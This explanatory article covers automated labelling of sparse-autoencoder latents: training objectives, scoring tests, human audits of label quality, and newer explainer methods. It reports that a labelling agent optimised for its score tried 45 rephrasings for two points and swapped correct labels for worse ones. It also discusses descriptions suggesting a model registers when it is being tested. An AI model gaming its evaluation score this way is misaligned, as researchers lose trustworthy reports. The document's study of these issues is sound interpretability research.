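# Automated labels for sparse-autoencoder latents: how they fail and how far to rely on them in deployment

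## What an SAE latent is and how its label is written

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero at any time. Each position in the list is a *latent* (many papers say "feature"), and latents tend to respond to things that a person can recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. One SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to inspect, so a second language model reads examples of text that a latent responds to and writes a short description, called the latent's *label*. It matters whether these labels are true, and in what sense, because researchers search them, build monitors on them, use them to choose latents for changing a model's behaviour, and consult them when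 they audit a model for safety.

### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called *activations*. Reading this vector one number (one "neuron") at a time works badly because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, that is, its own weighted mix of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts occur at once.

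An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, write the standard form as

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector for one token. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix $W_E$, adds a bias, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The outcome $h$ has one entry per latent, and a latent *fires* on a token when its entry is above zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce

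$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the latents' activations weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The full set of latents is the SAE's *dictionary*, and its size is the SAE's *width*.

An example with a two-dimensional activation and three latents shows what the two terms do. The decoder directions are three arrows of length 1 spread evenly around a circle, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. The encoder uses the same arrows as its rows, and the biases are zero. Suppose the model represents dates along $d_1$, recipes along $d_2$ and computer code along $d_3$. A token inside a date gives $x = (2, 0)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each arrow and gets 2, −1 and −1.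 The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so $h = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which reconstructs $x$ perfectly.

The values $h = (3, 1, 1)$ would rebuild $x$ just as well, since the three arrows add up to zero and raising every latent by 1 leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. The two solutions differ only in their sparsity penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the earlier solution has a loss of 0.2 and this one has a loss of 0.5, so training favours the earlier one, in which a single latent fires for dates. Now suppose a date and a recipe appear together, so that $x = d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$. The dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents fire, but because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, they interfere. Each latent fires at half the strength it should, and the rebuilt vector is half as long as the original.

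Real SAEs also leave a remainder. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Unlike the loss above, the loss for these SAEs multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder column in the penalty. Without that factor, an SAE could lower the penalty without changing its reconstructions, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns. Other designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

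The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. It has no term for meaning, but researchers hope that latents that meet these two goals will also be ones people can understand. Training produces a set of numbered directions without names. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, is number 31,164,353 in the largest of the three Claude dictionaries.

### How a label comes about

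The practice of having one language model describe the parts of another began with neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2. They released the results for all 307,200 neurons; more than 1,000 of the descriptions scored 0.8 or higher, but the vast majority scored poorly. SAE researchers adopted the method within months. The main reference for latents is *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, in which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline and ran it on SAEs for two openly available models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

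The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over a corpus and records where and how strongly each latent fires. Paulo and colleagues used a corpus of 10 million tokens, split into sequences of 256 tokens. The pipeline cannot describe a latent that never fires in the sample.

The label also depends a good deal on which examples the explainer, the language model that writes the label, receives. It is given 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. These can be the excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly, or a sample from the whole range of its activations, for instance equally from each decile. Paulo and colleagues show both labels for a latent that fires on "buffer" and its relatives. The explainer wrote about the concept of a buffer as something that separates or protects when it was given the strongest examples. A broad sample led to a looser label that also included "buff" and the television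 character Buffy, and this label predicted the latent's behaviour better (0.93 against 0.74 on the detection test described below). For a latent concerned with food, the strongest examples worked better. They produced a label about food that scored 0.89, while the broad sample produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, close to guessing.

The explainer then receives a prompt, which in the work of Paulo and colleagues marks the tokens on which the latent fires and lists their activation values after each excerpt. One worked example in the prompt has three snippets with the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked, and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Under the instructions, the explainer should write a short description, need not mention uninformative examples, and must not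 list possible interpretations. The example and instructions encourage the explainer to write one neat sentence regardless of what the latent does.

Software then stores the sentence under the latent's number. A *scorer*, which is also a language model and often the same one as the explainer, tests the label by using it to predict where the latent fires in excerpts the explainer has not seen. The *explanation score* measures how well these predictions match where the latent actually fires.

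Two tools come up constantly in this work, Delphi and Neuronpedia. Delphi is a library for the steps just described, maintained by the research group EleutherAI. Its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, recommends recording activations on at least 10 million tokens. Delphi splits each latent's excerpts into one set for writing the label and another for testing it. It can also show the explainer some text on which the latent does *not* fire, chosen to resemble the text on which it does, so that the explainer is less likely to settle on a pattern that both share. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, hosts the labels that Paulo and colleagues produced.

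Labelling large dictionaries by hand is impractical. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 280 working years to label the largest Claude dictionary. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million machine-written labels at \$200. EleutherAI estimated in a July 2024 post that labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost \$1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or \$8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about \$200,000 for earlier methods. Those are 2024 prices, and the totals matter less than the relative cost of writing and testing a label. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a detection test with 100 excerpts per latent at \$588 per 100,000 latents, so testing a label costs about thirty times as much as writing it.

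### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues introduced *simulation*. The scorer reads the label and an excerpt and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted values $s$ and the real ones $a$ over all tokens in the test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}.$$

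A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation. The prompt above gives the activations for its first idiom snippet. Suppose a scorer with the label "common idioms" guesses 8 for each word of that idiom.

| | and | he | was | over | the | moon | to | find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorer's guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

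The correlation is 0.95, even though all three guesses are wrong. Because the activations are so sparse, most of the score comes from finding the tokens where the latent fires at all. That observation led Paulo and colleagues to simpler tests, in which the scorer answers only yes or no.

In *detection*, the scorer is given five whole excerpts at a time and predicts which ones make the latent fire. One item in the prompt of Paulo and colleagues has the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The correct answer is yes for an excerpt about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski and for one that names a tackle and a guard. It is no for an excerpt about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*, one about videos that cannot carry advertisements, and one that mentions a defensive end from Louisiana State University. It is hard to find a reading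 of the label that includes the tackle and guard but excludes the defensive end, since all three are football positions and none is a tight end.

*Fuzzing* tests a label against individual tokens. The scorer is given excerpts with some words marked and judges whether every marked word fits the label. With the same football label, the Gronkowski excerpt with "tight end" marked gets a yes. The excerpt about the defensive end, with "defensive" and "to the" marked, gets a no because "to the" has nothing to do with football. A label can pass one test and fail the other. Paulo and colleagues found a latent whose label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label was right about the words the latent fired on but too vague about the sentences in which it fired on them.

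EleutherAI reported both tests as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the scorer's accuracy on cases where the correct answer is yes and its accuracy on cases where the correct answer is no. Their tests had 50 yes cases and 20 no cases. A scorer that always output yes would have a plain accuracy of 71% but a balanced accuracy of only 50%, the same as random guessing.

Tests in common use can be much smaller. For each latent, SAEBench assembles 14 sequences: 10 drawn at random, 2 on which the latent fires most strongly, and 2 sampled with a probability that increases with the activation. GPT-4o mini reads the label and predicts which sequences make the latent fire, and the score is its accuracy. One wrong prediction lowers the score by about seven percentage points. If the latent fires on none of the random sequences, as is usual for a sparse latent, predicting that it never fires would still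 score 71%. SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents to compare SAEs, so noise in a single latent's score matters much less there than it does to someone relying on that one latent.

### Six claims behind a label

Bricken and colleagues argued early on that a useful decomposition must provide an account of when each latent fires that makes sense on varied data, a consistent account of the latent's effects, and a set of latents that together explain a good part of what the network does. Anyone who acts on a label assumes some version of these conditions, plus a few things about the label itself. It helps to separate these assumptions into six claims, because each can fail while the others hold.

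1. When the latent fires, the labelled thing is present. The measure is *precision*, the share of the latent's firings in which the thing is there, or $P(\text{thing} \mid h_i > t)$ for latent $i$ and a threshold $t$, often zero. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity and tested it by having Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of a latent against its description. The Golden Gate Bridge latent's strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist sights, so the claim can be true at a high threshold and false at a low one.

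2. When the labelled thing is present, the latent fires. The measure is *sensitivity*, $P(h_i > t \mid \text{thing})$. Templeton and colleagues had more difficulty measuring this than specificity, since it requires an unbiased supply of text about the concept.

3. The dictionary has a live latent for whatever matters. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. This claim concerns the dictionary as a whole, and no single label can support it.

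4. Changing the latent changes behaviour as the label suggests. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. But explainers usually see only the text on which a latent fires, so a label of the usual kind contains no evidence about effects.

5. The score certifies the label: a high number means that the claims one cares about are true of this latent.

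6. The label picks out this latent and stays true after the model or the SAE changes. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest Claude dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest, so a phrase that identifies one latent in one SAE may fit many in the next.

Claims 1 and 2 are easy to confuse, partly because which one is called precision and which recall depends on what is being predicted. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and claim 2 fails because the latent stays at zero on most occurrences of "stop". The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, and claim 1 fails because the latent also fires after "won't", where the labelled thing is absent. EleutherAI describes the broad label as having high recall and low precision because it treats the label as a classifier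 that predicts the latent. Someone who builds a monitor uses the latent to detect the labelled thing, so for them the same label has high precision and low recall.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) turns several of these claims into formal tests. The first test covers claims 1 and 2 together (precision and recall, as EleutherAI uses the terms). It treats a label as a set of strings, so that "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", and checks whether the neuron fires on a string if and only if the string is in the set. The second test, for claim 4, gives the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaces the neuron's activation with the value it takes when the prompt contains a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the model's answer should change to match. Both tests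 can be applied to latents unchanged.

Claims 1 and 2 also hold only for a particular body of text. The pipeline writes and scores labels on a general corpus, but a monitor runs on the *deployment distribution*, the inputs that a system receives in use. When OpenAI released the first automatic labels, it warned that even a high-scoring label describes a correlation and could do very poorly on text unlike that used to produce it.

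Few uses need all six claims.

| Use | Always needs | Needs in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a latent by its label | 1, 6 | 3, if an empty result will count as evidence |
| Monitoring | 1, 2, 3, 6 | none |
| Steering | 4, 6 | 1 and 2, if the change applies only where the latent fires |
| Safety audit | 1, 6 | 2 and 3, for a finding of absence; 4, for a finding about causes |

A wrong label does the least harm in search, because a person usually reads the latent's excerpts before acting on it. A monitor raises an alarm when a latent fires, so a failure of claim 1 causes false alarms and a failure of claim 2 or 3 causes misses. The latent's effect on the output doesn't matter for monitoring. *Steering* means raising, lowering or fixing a latent's activation to change what the model does. It can work in contexts where the latent would never have fired, as it did with the bridge, in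 which case claims 1 and 2 hardly matter. They do matter for conditional steering, such as the SAEBench test that tries to remove hazardous biological knowledge by forcing certain latents to negative values whenever they fire.

The claims an audit needs depend on what it reports. To report that a model represented a concept on a given input, an auditor needs claim 1. Reporting no sign of the concept requires much more, because the dictionary must contain a latent for the concept and that latent must fire reliably. Claim 5 is not in the table because anyone who reads the score instead of testing the claims their use requires is relying on claim 5, whatever the use. How much each part of claim 6 matters also depends on the use. A search needs the label to lead to the right latent today, while a monitor that runs for a year also needs it to do so after every update to the model.

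## How often labels are wrong, and whether the explainer or the latent is at fault

A label can go wrong in two ways. The latent may respond to something definite that the explainer missed, in which case a better explainer or better excerpts can repair the label. Or the latent may fire on text with nothing in common, so that no short sentence could describe it, and the remedy is to use a different latent or train a different SAE. Both faults lower the explanation score, so a low score doesn't show which one occurred. Three groups of researchers have checked labels by hand, and their results differ a good deal in how many labels fail and how often the explainer is at fault.

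### Fifty labels checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the labels that Delphi produced for the first 50 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 latents and works on the activations of layer 20. For comparison, they also obtained a human label for each latent. On their definition, a good label meets five criteria:

- It accounts for most of the latent's activations.
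- It takes one or two short sentences.
- It allows for edge cases and weaker activations.
- It has a clear scope with definite boundaries.
- It states the latent's effect on the model's output, if there is a clear one.

Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which Parkhamchuk and Payne call a lack of sensitivity, though they apply the term to the label rather than the latent. Another seven described the text that triggers the latent, when the tokens it makes the model produce seemed to explain it better. Two labels were false, and three were unclear or far too long.

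Latent 36 had one of the false labels. Delphi's label was about "short substrings", but the latent fires on tokens that end in the letter "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne attribute the mistake to the difficulty language models have in spotting spelling patterns from a handful of examples. The pattern is definite, so the explainer is clearly at fault. Latent 44 had one of the unreadable labels, an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges. A 14-word label about temporal information in formal event announcements covered the same pattern.

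The 38% includes faults of differing seriousness. Only two of the 50 labels were plainly false. Excluding the three that were merely hard to read leaves 16 labels (32%) that could mislead a user about what the latent does. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval around 38% runs from roughly 26% to 52%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also applied criteria they had set themselves.

A bigger limitation here is that the audit has no category for a latent without a pattern, so it counts every failure against the label. A label might be too narrow because the explainer missed part of the pattern, or because the latent's weaker activations have so little in common that any readable label would leave most of them out.

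### An agent and human experts try to do better

If the explainer is at fault, a more careful investigator should write better labels. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this by building an agent, a language model that can use tools over many steps. It could read excerpts from across a latent's activation range, write new sentences and check whether the latent fired on them, steer the model under study, and score a draft label before revising it. In one case, the agent suspected that a latent responded to the word "video". It wrote sentences about music videos, found that the latent did not fire, and concluded that it responded to recorded evidence instead.

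This kind of work costs \$0.39 to \$1.70 per latent, roughly 2,000 to 8,500 times the cost Paulo and colleagues gave for a single-pass label.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to label latents using the tools on Neuronpedia, which include steering and trying their own prompts. They then scored all three sets of labels on the same 27 latents. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, was both explainer and scorer. Besides detection and fuzzing, they used an *embedding* test, which needs no scorer. It converts the label and each excerpt into vectors that represent their meaning, then checks whether the label is closer to the excerpts on which the latent fires than to the others.

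| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average of the three | Latents on which this label scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Delphi, single pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |

The summary at the top of their write-up gives 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This comparison is unfair to the humans, because 58% is only their score on the detection test, while the other two are averages over all three tests. The humans averaged 67.6%, 16 points behind Delphi rather than 26. Nearly all of that gap comes from detection and fuzzing, where a language model has to apply the label. On the embedding test, the human labels scored within two points of the others.

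Individual latents help explain the surprising result that experts with better tools did worse. Delphi labeled latent 1 "so far", and that label scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's more complete label, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word of each phrase activates the latent, scored 59%. For latent 11, the expert wrote that the latent anticipates a next token related to applications, which scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. Detection tests only whether the latent fires on an excerpt, so a statement about what comes next helps the scorer little. The expert's label for latent 7, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% and 26.5% on the two tests, well below random guessing, even though it had held up when the researchers tested it by hand.

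Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest a general reason. A latent's strongest activations often look clean, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. Someone who studies the whole range will add qualifications to the label. The scorer has trouble applying a rule with many qualifications, which is the kind of label the five criteria call for.

The agent received the score as feedback, and its behaviour shows the same pressure to score well. As its builders revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. On latent 7, it tried 45 rephrasings to gain two percentage points, without running any further experiments. In several runs, it reached a correct label partway through and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several label styles and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

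Parkhamchuk and Payne take the experts' low scores as weak evidence that the SAE limits how well any label can do, because many latents have no clean one-sentence description. The experts' scores support this poorly. On latent 1 a label reached 97.5%, so the SAE was not the limit there, and the expert lost because of how the scorer handled the wording. A comparison between kinds of latent supports the idea better. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% on five latents where a single token accounted for at least half of all activation, and 76.7% on another five where the most common token accounted for less than a tenth. But a latent that fires mostly on one word is also the easiest for a scorer to predict, so part of the difference may again come from the scorer. To find out how often the latent is at fault, someone has to read the excerpts and decide whether there is a pattern.

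### Sorting a whole dictionary

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) attempted this for all 16,384 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B with DECODE, an interface that helps a person sort latents by what went wrong. For each latent, it shows 20 excerpts, five from each of four bands of activation strength, so that the strongest ones do not dominate. It also shows three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each with scores from detection, fuzzing and the embedding test.

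Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each sorted the dictionary into five categories. The bracketed numbers in the table show how many latents each researcher sorted by hand.

| Category | At fault | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained: the labels capture what the excerpts share | neither | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
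| Noisy activation: the excerpts share no coherent pattern | SAE | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Incoherent splitting: two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | SAE | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Missed syntax: the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared word part | explainer | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Missed context: the labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | explainer | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |

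The experts called 45 to 51% of the latents well explained. They attributed 84 to 90% of the remaining cases to the SAE, nearly always because the latent looked noisy. Incoherent splitting was rare. In one example, a latent fired on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which activated another latent.

On these figures, better explainers would fix the labels of fewer than one latent in ten. But as the numbers in brackets show, experts categorised only about 1% of the latents themselves. Each expert worked for about two hours and placed 85 to 106 latents in a final category. A classifier trained on these decisions then sorted the rest, using summary statistics of each latent's scores, activations and agreement between explainers. This method assumes that latents with similar statistics have the same fault.

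To test the classifier, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 latents that at least one expert had sorted by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each categorised them without seeing the experts' choices, and the author then settled the final category after consulting the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference set therefore rests on one person's judgement, aided by a language model. They measured agreement with it using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the categories equally, with a maximum of 1. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The classifier's scores probably understate its quality on the full dictionary, because the reference set consists of latents sent to the experts, and the interface deliberately sends them ambiguous ones.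 Kim and colleagues conclude that the results are good enough to identify the main source of failure but too unreliable to diagnose a single latent.

Excluding split pairs, the experts blamed the explainer for 19 to 31% of the failures they sorted by hand. That share fell to 10 to 16% once the classifier had sorted the rest. Neither range is a reliable estimate, because the hand-sorted latents are not a random sample, but the explainers may be worse than the full table suggests.

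Whether a latent is judged "noisy" also depends on the expert. One expert read a label about things that are "missing", found few matches in the excerpts for latent 10361, and marked the label as inadequate. On a second look, the expert found the pattern expressed in different words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. Another expert said that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, so an expert might well have classed a latent for tokens ending in "u" as noisy. Kim and colleagues add that latents with several distinct meanings, and latents best described by their effect on the output, may deserve a category of their own. The five categories don't cover them, so some of the "noisy" latents could turn out to have a describable function.

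Kim and colleagues tried sorting latents with numerical thresholds alone. Their rule called a latent well explained if its average score was above 0.35 and it had passed an earlier check for splitting. It wrongly called 58% of the noisy latents in the reference set well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them, whereas the three experts' sessions identified 67 to 87%. The 0.35 threshold is very lenient, because random guessing scores 0.5 on each of the three tests, and a stricter one should let fewer noisy latents through. The rule recognised 84% of the latents that really were well explained, compared with only 55 to 75% for the experts, who were better at identifying noise but tended to reject good labels.

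### Why the audits disagree

The third audit is in an appendix to *SAEVerbalizer*, a paper by Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) about a new way of writing labels. They wanted to train a model on Neuronpedia's labels and first checked how good the labels were. They inspected 200 randomly chosen latents from an SAE with about 262,000 latents on Gemma 3 27B, a larger and newer model. For 155 of them, even the most strongly activating excerpts had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 23 had an accurate label and 22 an inaccurate one.

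| Audit | Model and SAE width | Latents | No clear pattern | Clear pattern, bad label | Good label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 50 | no such category | 38% (all failures) | 62% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 16,384 | 43–46% | 5–9% | 45–51% |
| Meng and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, 262,000 | 200 | 77.5% | 11% | 11.5% |

The share of good labels falls from 62% to 11.5% across the audits. The audits differ in model, width, layer, explainer and standard of judgement all at once, so one can't attribute the drop to any single cause. They also differ in how they sampled latents. Meng and colleagues inspected a "Matryoshka" SAE, whose training prioritises low-numbered latents. They noticed that latents with a clear pattern and a good label were more common among the low numbers, so an audit of only the first 50 latents would make the dictionary's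 labels look better than they are overall.

An explainer can be right or wrong only on latents with a clear pattern. Among these, Meng and colleagues found a wrong label on 22 of 45, or 49%, while the equivalent figure from the experts in DECODE is 9 to 16%. Much of this difference may come from the number of labels. The DECODE experts had phrases from three explainers and recorded a miss only when the pattern was absent from all of them, whereas each latent in the other audit had one existing label. If so, using several explainers is an easy way to reduce explainer faults. It does not help with latents in the "no clear pattern" column, which are the larger problem in both audits that include that column.

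The first check before relying on a label is therefore whether excerpts from the whole range of activations have anything in common. This check needs to come before reading the label, as the expert who started from "missing" found out. It is worth checking whether the label describes the pattern only if the excerpts share one.

### Whether newer explainers help

Several recent methods generate labels or descriptions without using excerpts. They feed a vector from inside the model to a language model that has learned to describe such vectors. How much their results mean depends on what the researchers tested them against.

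Meng and colleagues' method, SAEVerbalizer, adds a latent's decoder direction to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a fixed prompt ending in "The target concept is:". Training adjusts the layers above the point where the direction is added until the model completes the sentence with the latent's label from Neuronpedia. Because their audit had shown that the existing labels were poor, Meng and colleagues first used another language model, Qwen3-30B, to filter out latents that had a vague label or no consistent pattern. After training, labelling a new latent takes one short completion and no search through millions of tokens. The method also works on a second SAE of a different width at the same layer.

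Their test measures agreement with other labels. Qwen3-30B compares each new label with the filtered Neuronpedia label and accepts it if the two mean the same thing, overlap strongly, or are closely associated. The best version agreed on 52 to 56% of test latents from across the dictionary and on 80.5% of low-numbered ones. For an SAE near the end of the same model, agreement across the dictionary was only about 25%.

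Meng and colleagues say that agreement between labels does not establish correctness, and a disagreement can favour the new label. Neuronpedia describes latent 14949 as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer produced "forever", the token with the strongest activation in every excerpt examined. A more serious concern is that SAEVerbalizer was trained only on latents that passed the filter. It never saw a latent for which the right answer was "no clear pattern", so it was not trained to give that answer and will presumably produce a clear concept for noisy latents too.

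*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels against the latents themselves. Its explainer also receives a decoder direction, and it first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels before two further rounds of training. For each latent, the explainer proposes six labels, another language model writes four short texts to fit each label, and the target model reads the texts. A label's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces in the latent. Direct preference optimization then trains the explainer to prefer a high-scoring label over a clearly lower-scoring one from the same six, so that plausible labels that fail to activate the latent serve as examples of what to avoid.

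He and colleagues evaluated SAEExplainer on 300 new latents from each of six layers, two in each of three models. For their main measure, generative accuracy, a language model writes ten sentences from a label, and they count how many activate the latent to at least half its recorded maximum. They compared SAEExplainer with Activation Oracles, an earlier method for questioning a model's activations in plain language, and with Neuronpedia's default labels by GPT-4o mini and newer ones by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAEExplainer had the highest generative accuracy in all six layers, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points over the best alternative. The default labels did much worse. On layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, they scored 34%, compared with 56% for Claude's labels and 58% for SAEExplainer's. So using a stronger model with the old method gives most of the improvement over the default.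 The significance tests for that layer covered the default and GPT-5 labels but not Claude's, which were the closest competitor on this measure.

Even the best labels often failed. Generative accuracy ranged from 27% to 58% across the six layers, so in most layers about half or more of the sentences written to fit a label did not strongly activate its latent. Some of these failures may be due to the latents rather than the labels, but the experiment does not separate the two causes.

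The reward in training also closely resembles generative accuracy, although He and colleagues used different prompts for the two. Both measures test whether text that fits the label activates the latent, but not whether the label accounts for the other text on which the latent fires. A label can therefore score very well by naming one narrow, powerful trigger. SAEExplainer labelled one Llama latent as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates". A text about such titles reached an activation of 12.4, four times the recorded maximum, while a text based on GPT-5's label, verbs ending in "-s", reached zero. This shows that the word in a film title is a strong trigger and that GPT-5's label was at best much too broad, but not how many of the latent's ordinary activations have anything to do with films. He and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off of this kind. When the explainer chose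 among more candidates, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at identifying the latent's effect on the model's output.

A small human test is somewhat reassuring. Three annotators read a label and two texts, one that strongly activated the latent and one that did not, and chose the text that fitted the label. On average, they were right on 43.7 of 50 latents with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's and 31 with the default ones. Guessing would give 25. Because the test uses real activating text, labels that are too narrow should score worse. But it uses only strong activations, and Parkhamchuk and Payne found the noise in the weaker ones.

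If noisy latents are the main problem, one response is to do without latents. *Natural language autoencoders*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a whole activation vector in English. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation vector for a token and writes a few short descriptive fragments. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for bringing the reconstructed vector close to the original, which requires no reference label or judge. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

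Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the vector. A false description can also do that. If the verbalizer wrote "a recipe" whenever the model was reading about chemistry, and the reconstructor learned to turn "a recipe" into the chemistry vector, the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description was wrong. Anthropic's training makes such a crude code unlikely, because the verbalizer starts by imitating summaries that Claude wrote of the preceding text, and a penalty keeps it close to that style. These measures keep the output readable, but they don't test whether any particular statement in it is true.

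Anthropic also used interventions to test descriptions. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the description identified something the model uses.

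Other claims are harder to confirm in this way, such as the claim in some descriptions that the model believes it is being tested. Making the prompts more realistic, or steering the model away from such awareness, moves the measure in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond the same way. The experiments therefore support the claim that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but not that the model believes it is being tested. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes instead of single claims, and confirms findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

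## Latents with more than one meaning

The audits found many latents whose excerpts share no pattern. A latent can also be *polysemantic*, meaning that its excerpts show two or more clear but unrelated patterns. Researchers replaced neurons with latents because neurons had this same fault. If the label names only one of the patterns, it is false whenever the latent fires on another. This violates claim 1, that the labelled thing is present when the latent fires.

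### One concept, several or none

A latent counts as polysemantic here only if it fires on two or more unrelated patterns and each accounts for a sizeable share of its firings. Three other kinds of latent can look much the same in a list of excerpts.

| Kind of latent | When it fires | How the label "A" does |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic | On A, and separately on B, which is unrelated | Precision equals A's share of the firings |
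| Broad | On A and on B, both examples of C | Low precision, but the label "C" would be right |
| Conjunction | Only where A and B occur together | Full precision, but the latent misses A without B |
| Noisy | Sometimes on A, and on many other things | Low precision, and no short list of concepts repairs it |

Whether a latent is broad or polysemantic depends on what counts as one concept. The "buffer" latent that Paulo and colleagues examined also fires on "buff" and on the name Buffy. It has one meaning if a shared spelling counts as a concept, and at least three otherwise. Someone building a monitor for computer memory errors would have to treat it as polysemantic either way. Meng and colleagues used a judging model to filter labels for training. They told it to accept a list of terms only if the terms described a single property of the marked tokens, and to reject latents that mixed unrelated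 meanings even when the surrounding sentences had similar topics.

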